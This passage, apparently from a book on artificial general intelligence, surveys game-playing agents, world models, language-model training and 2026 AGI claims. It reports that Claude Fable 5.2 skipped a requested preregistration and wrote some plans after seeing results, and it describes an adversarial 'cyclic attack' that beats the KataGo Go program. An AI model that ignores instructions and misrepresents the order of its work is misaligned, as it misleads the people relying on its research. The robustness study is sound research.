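Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) distinguish the first two claims in *A Generalist Agent*, noting that researchers reuse an algorithm's design and settings much more often than its weights, the numbers a network adjusts during training. The third claim, about transfer, is the closest to the definition of general intelligence.

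### One algorithm, retrained for each game

In 2013, researchers at the London company DeepMind introduced the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play 1980s Atari games. According to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), its only input was raw pixels. The earlier agent MC-AIXI had needed ready-made signals for walls and ghosts.

DQN estimates the value of every possible action on the current screen. Suppose it estimates that moving left is worth 6 points. It moves left, scores nothing, and estimates that the best action on the next screen is worth 10. Each step of delay reduces the value of future points by 1%, so the new estimate for moving left is 0 + 0.99 × 10, or 9.9. Training shifts the estimate from 6 towards 9.9. After millions of screens, the network also assigns high values to moves that score nothing themselves but lead to points later.

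The 2015 version of DQN reached 75% of a professional tester's score on only 29 of 49 Atari games, though the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits it with human-level play on all 49. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where random moves almost never get the player past the several obstacles before the first reward. In 2020 another system succeeded on 57 Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, but like DQN it trained separately on each game.

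It is also unclear how much of DQN's success depended on deep learning. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) looked for the assumptions in DQN's network that suited it to Atari games and built them into a simple linear method, which did about as well. This is close to an ablation of deep learning, and it suggests that Atari games share a structure that designers can exploit without a deep network.

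AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone:

1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to explore the promising moves and choose one.
3. The program plays whole games against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games.

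The network learned to ignore most possibilities, which greatly reduced the combinatorial explosion. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while the leading program Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero still won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. GPS needed a programmer to rank the differences for each puzzle, whereas AlphaZero learned its own heuristics.

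AlphaZero learned each game with a separate network. It practised on a perfect simulator, since the rules of chess determine exactly what follows from each move, and it played about 44 million games of chess against itself. Most tasks outside games have no simulator that fast or accurate.

### Training inside a learned model

One solution is for the agent to learn its own simulator, or world model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe an agent called DreamerV3 that trains like this:

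1. An encoder compresses each screen into a short code, and a second network keeps a running summary of what has happened.
2. From the summary and an action, the world model learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the game will continue. It also learns to reconstruct the screen from the code, so that the code keeps the important information.
3. Starting from situations in its stored experience, the agent runs the world model forward for 16 imaginary steps, using codes instead of images.
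4. A network called the critic estimates the value of each imaginary situation, including rewards that would come after the 16 steps.
5. Another network, the actor, learns to favour actions that did better than the critic expected.
6. The actor plays the real game, which supplies new experience for the world model.

DreamerV3 does not search ahead when it plays. It does its planning in advance, by practising in imagination.

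Rewards differ greatly in size between tasks, which is one reason earlier methods needed retuning. DreamerV3 compresses them with a function called symlog, which for positive numbers is ln(x + 1). Rewards of 1 and 1,000 become about 0.7 and 6.9, so a thousandfold difference shrinks to about tenfold. With this and similar techniques, Hafner and colleagues used one configuration on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and 3D mazes. They report that it outperformed specialised methods that experts had tuned.

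DreamerV3 was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of lessons. A player has to gather wood, make tools and mine better materials before reaching a diamond. Hafner and colleagues write that DreamerV3 finds diamonds reliably, but *TransDreamerV3* (2025) describes it as solving the task only occasionally. Both can be right, because Hafner and colleagues counted how many trained agents ever found a diamond, and an agent can do that while failing in most of its games.

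This is much stronger evidence for a general learning method than MC-AIXI's results on nine small problems, for which researchers had to choose different settings. It still supports only the first claim, because an agent that has found diamonds in Minecraft has to start over with an untrained network to learn an Atari game.

### One network for 604 tasks

Reed and colleagues tested the second claim with Gato, a DeepMind network that used the same weights for every task. They converted text, images, button presses and robot arm movements into sequences of numbers, and trained Gato to predict the next item, as a language model does. To play a game, Gato predicted the next button press.

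Gato learned mostly by imitation. For the simulated tasks, Reed and colleagues first needed specialist agents, whose recorded play they used as training data. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of 604 control tasks, where 0% was the score for random actions and 100% was the specialist's score. It reached average human scores on 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44, so at that size, training on a broader range of tasks produced a considerably less skilled player.

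Reed and colleagues tested whether training on many tasks helped with new ones by holding back four tasks and training a smaller version of Gato on the rest. They then gave it a limited number of demonstrations of each new task and compared it with networks that had less prior training or none.

Training Gato on its full dataset helped most with swinging up a pole on a cart and with a simulated assembly task. It also helped with collecting apples in a 3D maze, but training only on other tasks in the same maze software helped just as much. On the Atari game Boxing, a network with no prior training did better than Gato, even though Gato's training data included dozens of other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suggest that Boxing looked too different from the training data.

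The full-size Gato did better at learning a new task on a real robot arm, which had previously only stacked red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated ones, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on the blue-on-green demonstrations succeeded 0.5% of the time. So Gato transferred what it had learned between similar tasks, but showed little sign of a general ability to learn games.

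### Unseen games

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a more direct test of the third claim. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a small version of Gemini, a language model that also accepts images, first on recordings of people playing and then by reinforcement learning. The resulting agent, SIMA 2, sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. It trained on seven commercial games and three research environments.

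The team then tested SIMA 2 on two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village. The Minecraft test had 50 kinds of task. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of them, while an earlier agent, SIMA 1, completed tasks in only two.

People who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempt at about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a human newcomer, though it warns against reading much into the comparison. The team could use only first attempts because people learned so fast that within two or three tasks they understood the game and no longer counted as newcomers. SIMA 2 has a short memory of its interactions and needs further training to improve in a new game.

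The team also tested Gemini without the game training. Despite considerable work on the models' instructions, the small version succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks in the training environments and a larger one on 7.0%. SIMA 1, which had game training but no language model at its core, was weak in new games. Combining the two therefore seems to produce abilities that neither produces alone, the kind of result OpenCog's developers had hoped for. The comparison with SIMA 1 does not fully isolate the language model's effect, because SIMA 2's training also differed in other ways.

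After the game training, the model also scored 15% lower than Gemini on a mathematics test and almost 20% lower on a science test. The SIMA Team calls these reductions modest, and they are small compared with the near-total loss of conversational ability that other researchers have seen in such models. But an agent that loses some of its ability in mathematics and science while learning to play games is still a poor example of accumulating abilities.

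SIMA 2 can also practise without human demonstrations. In the game ASKA, one Gemini model proposed tasks, the agent attempted them, and another Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. On a fixed set of tasks, the agent at first reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of training, it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players. Because Gemini assigned the scores, they are less reliable than a count from the game itself. But the improved agent also got much further through the game when following people's instructions, and built a shelter within an hour.

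Other teams have trained agents on many more games. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a network that learned from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, this training raised its success rate by up to 52% in relative terms (for example, from 20% to about 30%) compared with a network trained from scratch. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports results close to or better than those of new human players on most of the unseen browser games tested, but the researchers paused the games while the model computed its next move.

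Pausing doesn't remove the difficulty of finishing a task. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports results from GameWorld, which has 170 tasks in 34 games and also pauses for the model. Agents often moved towards the objective without reaching it. (The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are a separate test, on which the best scores are now high.)

By 2026, agents could do some useful things in games they had not trained on, which DQN and AlphaZero were not built to do. Much of the improvement came from starting with a network already trained on a vast amount of text and images.

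### A paddle a few pixels higher

Earlier agents that started from scratch often failed after tiny changes to a familiar game. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained the A3C agent on the standard game, then tested it without further training on altered versions. In one version, they only moved the paddle up by a few pixels.

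They compared A3C with their own system, Schema Networks, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects, such as what happens when a ball hits a wall. The system then plans backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. Schema Networks scored an average of 36 on standard Breakout. The table gives average scores on the altered versions.

| Change to the game | A3C, image only | A3C with object data | Schema Networks |
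|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle slightly higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Target that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

A person who understood the paddle's purpose would hardly notice the first change. A3C had apparently learned which movements to make for which patterns of pixels, but not that the paddle controls the ball.

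Schema Networks had an advantage because Kansky and colleagues gave it a list of the objects on the screen and their parts, which is the kind of help Brooks complained about. But A3C still did badly when it received similar information (middle column).

The experiment has other weaknesses. A3C trained on only 200,000 frames, compared with the 50 million that DQN used for each Atari game, and its scores varied widely. Kansky and colleagues also don't give A3C's score on the standard game, so we can't tell how much the changes reduced it. The result is good evidence that an agent can learn a game without learning concepts that carry over to a slightly different one, but weaker evidence that no amount of training could fix this. It also provides little evidence about agents like SIMA 2, which start with knowledge from outside the game.

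### Beating a superhuman Go program

Longer training doesn't necessarily remove such gaps, as the Go program KataGo shows. KataGo learns from self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent played against this copy and learned only from its own side of the games.

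An adversarial program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, although it was not good at Go in general. In its main method, the cyclic attack, it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to recognise the danger until it can no longer save the ring, and loses all of it at once. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo with the same attack without a computer's help, and the attack also works on other superhuman Go programs.

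The weakness seemed easy to correct, since even a novice can learn to defend against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences.

KataGo's developer had already introduced the first defence, starting some of the program's practice games from positions that contained the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Both defences worked well against the attacks KataGo had practised on. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved versions.

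The table shows how often these won. "Visits" measures how much KataGo searched before each move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level at about 64 visits or more. The 4% figure comes from the project's web page *Iterated adversarial training*, and the 27% figure comes from its page *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Version of KataGo | Visits | Wins for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
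| December 2023, practice positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version and attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, more practice positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| Same version and attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Same version, different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched more, but none of them removed the weakness. The attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent. Nearly all the successful attacks still used a ring and differed only in ways that a person would find minor.

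The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, which has a different design. *Beyond the Board* reports that a retrained attacker beat this version too, even when the defender searched enough to play at a superhuman level. The fault therefore isn't limited to one kind of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn about situations those copies avoid. No one appears to have since published a defence that withstands new attackers.

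The contest behind the 97% figure was arguably unfair, because the attacker could play any number of games against an opponent that never changed. A human champion might also lose to someone who could replay the same game against them thousands of times. But this doesn't explain why KataGo kept losing to new versions of the same trick after practising against it, when a person can understand the idea from one explanation. Superhuman skill at Go evidently doesn't require a concept that amateurs pick up easily, so high scores are a poor guide to what an agent has understood.

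### Learning from experience

David Silver, who helped create AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, think agents should rely much more on experience. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, their April 2025 paper "Era of Experience" predicts that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience, and that experience will eventually supply far more data than people have written. Silver regards language models as limited because they are built on human knowledge. He and Sutton want agents that use world models to predict the consequences of their actions and keep adapting for months or years.

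AlphaZero is the best evidence for this view, since it surpassed human players without studying their games. But it had an exact simulator and a clear result after every game. If an agent had to wait one day for the result of each attempt, 44 million attempts would take about 120,000 years. Many real goals, such as running a school well, also have no agreed score. A good world model would reduce the number of real attempts needed, and DreamerV3 shows that this can work in games and simulations. SIMA 2's practice in ASKA is a step towards agents that set and score their own tasks. However, Gemini set and scored those tasks, so the practice is not evidence that experience can replace human knowledge.

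Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company is valued at $5 billion and wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. The public evidence for its approach is still mainly Silver's earlier work on those systems.

Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two argue that the world is always much more complex than any agent, so an agent must continually update its approximations. Current networks have trouble doing this because new training can damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and because they can gradually lose the ability to learn anything new.

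In 2024, Sutton and colleagues reported tests of a remedy for the second problem. They trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in succession, each of which required telling two kinds of object apart. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on early tasks to 77% on the 2,000th. Their method, continual backpropagation, preserved the networks' ability to learn by repeatedly resetting a few of the least useful units. It also worked on a simulated walking robot when the friction of the ground kept changing. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, a different problem that these experiments did not solve, "totally curable" with related ideas.

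### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, agrees that agents need world models but doubts that they should learn mostly through reinforcement learning, because it needs so many attempts. He wants machines to learn how the world behaves mainly by watching it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the general appeal of world models, which is that agents could reuse knowledge about objects and physical dynamics across tasks and environments.

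LeCun objects to language models partly because text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and receives about 2 megabytes per second through the eyes. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is rough, since most of what the eyes receive is repetitive. People born blind also develop general intelligence with far less sensory data. Many models now train on images and video as well as text.

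His other objection is that errors compound over a long answer, as they do over any long task. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has a small chance of taking the answer off course. But this makes long answers unreliable only if the model can't recover. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can produce a long, correct answer, as the 2025 Olympiad results show. The objection is stronger for robots, because some physical mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone.

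In 2022 LeCun proposed an architecture with separate modules for perception, memory, goals, prediction and action. Unlike DreamerV3's world model, its world model doesn't have to reconstruct images. If a car is approaching a junction, the model should predict whether the car will turn and ignore how the leaves move on the trees behind it. LeCun calls this type of world model a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

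The best-known test is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings, which taught it how a robot's actions change what the camera sees. A person gives it a picture of the goal, and the system predicts the results of many sequences of movements, carries out the first step of the best one, and then plans again. On robot arms in two laboratories where it had never trained, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65–80% of the time.

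This is real transfer, and learning from video clearly reduced the amount of robot data the model needed. But the tasks were short and simple, and for picking and placing, people also had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages, so they had already done some of the planning. The experiment also tested only part of LeCun's design, without the modules that would let a machine set its own subgoals or plan over hours instead of seconds. LeCun has left Meta to found a company that develops world models.

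## Large language models: one network across many domains

SIMA 2 owed much of its success in unfamiliar games to the language model it started from. A large language model can translate a letter, explain a court ruling and write a computer program with the same weights. OpenCog stalled when its developers had to connect specialised parts. A language model avoids that problem, so the debate about it is mostly over whether its breadth counts as general intelligence.

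### How one network learns many tasks

Most of the breadth comes from pre-training, in which the network learns to predict text one token at a time:

1. The network receives the start of a passage, such as "The capital of Australia is".
2. It gives every possible next token a probability.
3. The training program looks up the token that really came next and calculates a penalty of −log₂(p), where p is the probability the network gave that token. If "Canberra" had a probability of 25%, the penalty is 2 bits. At 50% it is 1 bit.
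4. A method called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly so that the penalty would be smaller next time.

Large language models are trained on a single task, predicting the next token, but the text covers nearly everything people write about. Predicting the end of a proof takes different knowledge from predicting the end of a recipe. In 2020 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-3 could also pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The user can describe the task in ordinary English instead of writing the task environment that GPS required.

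Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its own answers. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and two reach the right answer. If each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.25. The two correct solutions have rewards 0.75 above the average, so training makes their tokens more likely and the tokens in the other six somewhat less likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training raised one model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, without any worked solutions from people.

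People still choose the training text, write or collect the problems, build the graders and decide what form an answer must take. This help is different in kind from what GPS received, because one grader for mathematics can serve for millions of problems. But automatic grading favours subjects where a program can reliably recognise a good answer, such as algebra, over those where no program can, such as writing a funeral speech. This is probably one reason these models are jagged, meaning far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others that seem about as hard.

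The training text also makes generality difficult to test. MC-AIXI certainly had no exposure to tic-tac-toe before its first game. But when a model has been trained on much of the internet, outsiders usually can't tell whether a task that seems new to the person who set it is also new to the model.

### Sparks and the ENIAC

The best-known early claim came in March 2023 from Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Their paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", described experiments with an early version of GPT-4. Although this version had been trained only on text, it wrote code that drew a crude but recognisable unicorn when asked. The researchers then deleted the horn from the code and asked the model, in a fresh session, to put it back. It put the horn on the head, so it could at least roughly match the shapes in the code to the parts of the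 animal.

Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete version of an AGI. They also reported clear failures. GPT-4 correctly answered only 58% of problems such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, with random single digits, though it did far better when told to write out the steps. They admitted that their approach was informal. They had picked the tasks themselves and couldn't inspect the full training data, so the paper is better evidence that GPT-4 can do many kinds of tasks than that it can handle new ones.

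In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (October 2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the language models of that year had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They predicted that people would later regard these models as the first true examples of AGI, just as they now regard the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They described the models as general in five ways: topics, tasks, types of input (such as text and images), languages, and the ability to follow new instructions. They gave most weight to the last because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to any task someone can describe.

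The ENIAC is a good example of a prototype. Later engineers replaced its vacuum tubes, its decimal arithmetic and the cables that operators had to replug for each program, but they kept the principle that one machine can run any program. The comparison with language models is weakest on this principle. One can prove that a machine with the ENIAC's kinds of instructions could carry out any computation, given enough memory and time. Nobody has a comparable proof about what a trained language model will succeed at, so the evidence for its generality has to come from test results.

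Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also limited their claim to information tasks that people can do, that users can pose in ordinary language and that have a measurable result. This excludes most physical work and any job where the hard part is finding out what the task is. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called their article an "epic act of goal-post shifting" in his reply, *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023).

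### The Nature comment

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that current AI already has human-level general intelligence. Erika Johnson, who reported on the comment for the University of California, wrote that the four work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science at its San Diego campus and had discussed the question for a year.

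They begin with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. They think Turing would have accepted today's systems as intelligent. They also argue that it's unreasonable to demand that a machine be good at everything, since no person is.

Success in the imitation game is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it sounds, because it can depend on a few paragraphs of human advice. In 2025, Cameron Jones and a colleague reported that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations when a prompt told the model what sort of person to imitate. Without that prompt, judges took the same model for the human 36% of the time.

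The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the *Nature* comment slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). A system can have general intelligence and still be well below human level on many tasks, so the comment makes a better case for general intelligence than for AGI.

### Astra, Fable and "jagged AGI"

By September 2026, company executives were claiming that AGI had arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman said that people might look back on the model as the moment AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. He had already declared AGI achieved that March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

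AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or named a test. Both also lead companies that profit if customers believe them. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* that he was sure people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

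In his newsletter One Useful Thing on 9 November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, more cautiously called Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". He defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. This limited standard excludes physical work, dealing with people and, as he acknowledges, most actual jobs.

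Mollick based this on tasks he made up. He asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, a task for which he could find no public instructions. It read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights and the knob, and wrote six playable games on its first attempt. He also asked it to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major factual errors, but the first version was so dull that he told it to start again, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells.

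For the research task, Fable chose a question about company registration fees, found suitable data and wrote a paper that Mollick thought better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked Fable to preregister the study, which means publicly fixing the methods in advance. It didn't, and it wrote some of its plans after it had earlier results.

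He did not consider these simple errors. Fable could fix nearly all the problems within minutes once he pointed them out, but it didn't find them itself. This fits how developers train such models, since no program can reliably grade whether a course is dull or a paper is too long. The trials are still one person's impressions, and few readers can check them. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but couldn't afford to repeat any of it.

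### Does one ability explain the scores?

If language models have something like general intelligence, a model that is good at one kind of test should tend to be good at others. It does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this pattern in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number for each model. The method comes from a 2025 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks":

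expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the capability of the model.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- α (alpha) is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

A model whose capability C equals a test's difficulty D should score 50%. If α is 0.1, a model with C 10 points above D should score about 73%, and one 20 points above about 88%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

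The evidence for a single capability is that such a simple formula fits the scores fairly well. The index itself is not evidence, because the formula assumes a single capability from the start. David Ilić tested the idea more directly in 2023. He analysed the scores of 1,232 language models and found that one common factor accounted for 85% of the variation. Psychologists have long found a similar factor, called *g*, in human test results.

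But a common factor need not be a common ability. In a primary school, children with bigger feet know more words because both increase with age. Among children of exactly the same age, the connection nearly disappears. Language models' abilities likewise improve together when developers use more computing power, more data and better training methods.

Suppose two skills are unrelated, but developers improve both by 10 points a year for five years. Within each year, individual models vary independently on each skill with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance due to the year is 200 and the variance due to individual differences is 25, so the correlation between the two skills across all the models is 200 ÷ 225, or about 0.89. An analyst would find a strong common factor, even though improving one skill in a particular model would not improve the other.

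Ilić found a correlation of only 0.49 between a model's size and its score on the common factor, so size alone doesn't explain the factor. But size is a poor measure of how much training a model received, since a small recent model may have trained on far more text than a large old one. Researchers would learn more by comparing models trained with the same amount of compute, or by training one model on a single subject and seeing what else improves.

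Epoch's researchers found a second factor, which they named "Claudiness". It mainly distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which tended to be better at acting as agents and worse at vision and advanced mathematics than their overall level would suggest. This factor seems to result from one company's training priorities, which is a reason to suspect that the first factor partly reflects priorities that all the companies share.

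### A profile of ten abilities

A single number also hides what a model can't do at all. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth 10 points. The abilities come from a theory of human cognition that psychologists built up over a century of analysing test results.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
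|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The improvement in two years was large but uneven. The most serious gap was in storing long-term memories, where both models scored zero. A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so anything it learns in a conversation, such as a person's name, is lost when the conversation ends.

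Developers get around this by having the harness save notes and put them back into the prompt later. Hendrycks and colleagues don't count this as memory. A note preserves only what the model wrote down. People also rely on notebooks, but someone who has to read their own notes on how to ride a bicycle every morning is much worse off than someone who has learned to ride.

The total depends on the equal weights. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, even though it would be like an employee who starts every day as if it were the first. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that a high total could hide such a crippling weakness. Their list also describes how abilities cluster in people, and they may not cluster the same way in a machine.

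### Astra's scores and the tests nobody has run

Astra scores far higher than GPT-5 in some areas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored about 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that can take specialists days. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions by experts in more than a hundred subjects, Astra scored 57.2% using tools such as web search.

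The gap between these scores reflects errors in the second test's answer key as well as its greater difficulty. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions and found that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the official answers, so correct responses to those questions would lose marks.

OpenAI's launch post is also an imperfect source. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of the post and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. A rival model's FrontierMath score dropped by almost ten points. These changes could be honest corrections, but they are a good reason to prefer results from outside testers.

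AGI Society, an association of researchers who work on AGI, set out to compare Astra with the tests that people have proposed for general intelligence over the years. They include Turing's imitation game, an employment test in which a machine has to do ordinary paid jobs, and a test attributed to Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. There is no generally accepted test, and researchers have not tried Astra directly on many of the abilities that the proposals cover. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. (The unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 are an exception, since the organisation that runs that test evaluated Astra itself.)

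AGI Society also distinguishes between what one system achieves and what several achieve together. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a proposed proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of a famous unsolved problem. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and verify it. If one system finds a proof and another checks it, neither has shown that it can do both. A list of everything "AI" achieved in a month combines the work of several systems, so it doesn't show that any one of them is AGI.

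The list also includes ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, chose for a bet at the end of 2024. They include following the plot of an unfamiliar film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing long programs without bugs from an ordinary description, and converting plain-language mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three others are writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. Success on eight of the ten would count as strong evidence of generality.

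When Astra came out, Marcus wrote in a comment quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This is limited evidence that AI can't do them, because a system can't succeed at a task that nobody has formally set it. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof resembles the proof-checking task, but formalising one proof falls far short of being able to formalise any proof.

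The pass mark of eight tasks is also so high that hardly any human being would pass. Only seven of the tasks are within reach of ordinary competent people, so a system has to do at least one of the three that win prizes. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes a similar complaint, and adds that Marcus, one of the many co-authors of *A Definition of AGI*, had helped to write a more moderate definition. We would therefore learn little about whether a machine had general intelligence if it failed the Marcus–Brundage test, but a pass would be impressive evidence.

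### Can success show how a model works?

The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat thinks no list of test results could settle the question. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), he argues that a system can pass a test by a general method or by one that works only on that test, and that the score doesn't show which it used. Inferring general intelligence from success is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A student who knows the subject will pass, but a student who passed may just have seen the answer key.

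This is logically right, but an experimenter can design a test that a shortcut would probably fail. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* uses him as an example of success by shortcut. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered the shortcut from Hans's behaviour alone. He had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans failed because he had been relying on cues from their faces and posture.

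Roitblat would probably accept this much, since he calls for experiments that test whether a competence is general. He also argues that a language model's success depends on what people contribute, including the training data, the design of the network, the way words are converted to numbers, the choice of problems, the feedback and the prompt. On his account, the machine only adjusts its weights. He calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt".

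One of Roitblat's examples is a study in which a language model working alone diagnosed patients better than doctors who had access to the same model. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the model's prompt, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the experiment mostly compared good prompts with bad ones.

This is the first of the four questions about any result, who supplied the representation, and it is a fair question. But Roitblat's list mixes two kinds of help. Engineers choose the number of layers once, and the same network then works on tax law and poetry, whereas a GPS task environment worked for only one kind of problem. Only help with the particular task, such as a carefully refined prompt, counts strongly against a claim of generality. Roitblat also understates the machine's part. "Adjusting weights" describes how a network learns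 but leaves out what it has learned, just as "strengthening connections between neurons" leaves out what a student knows.

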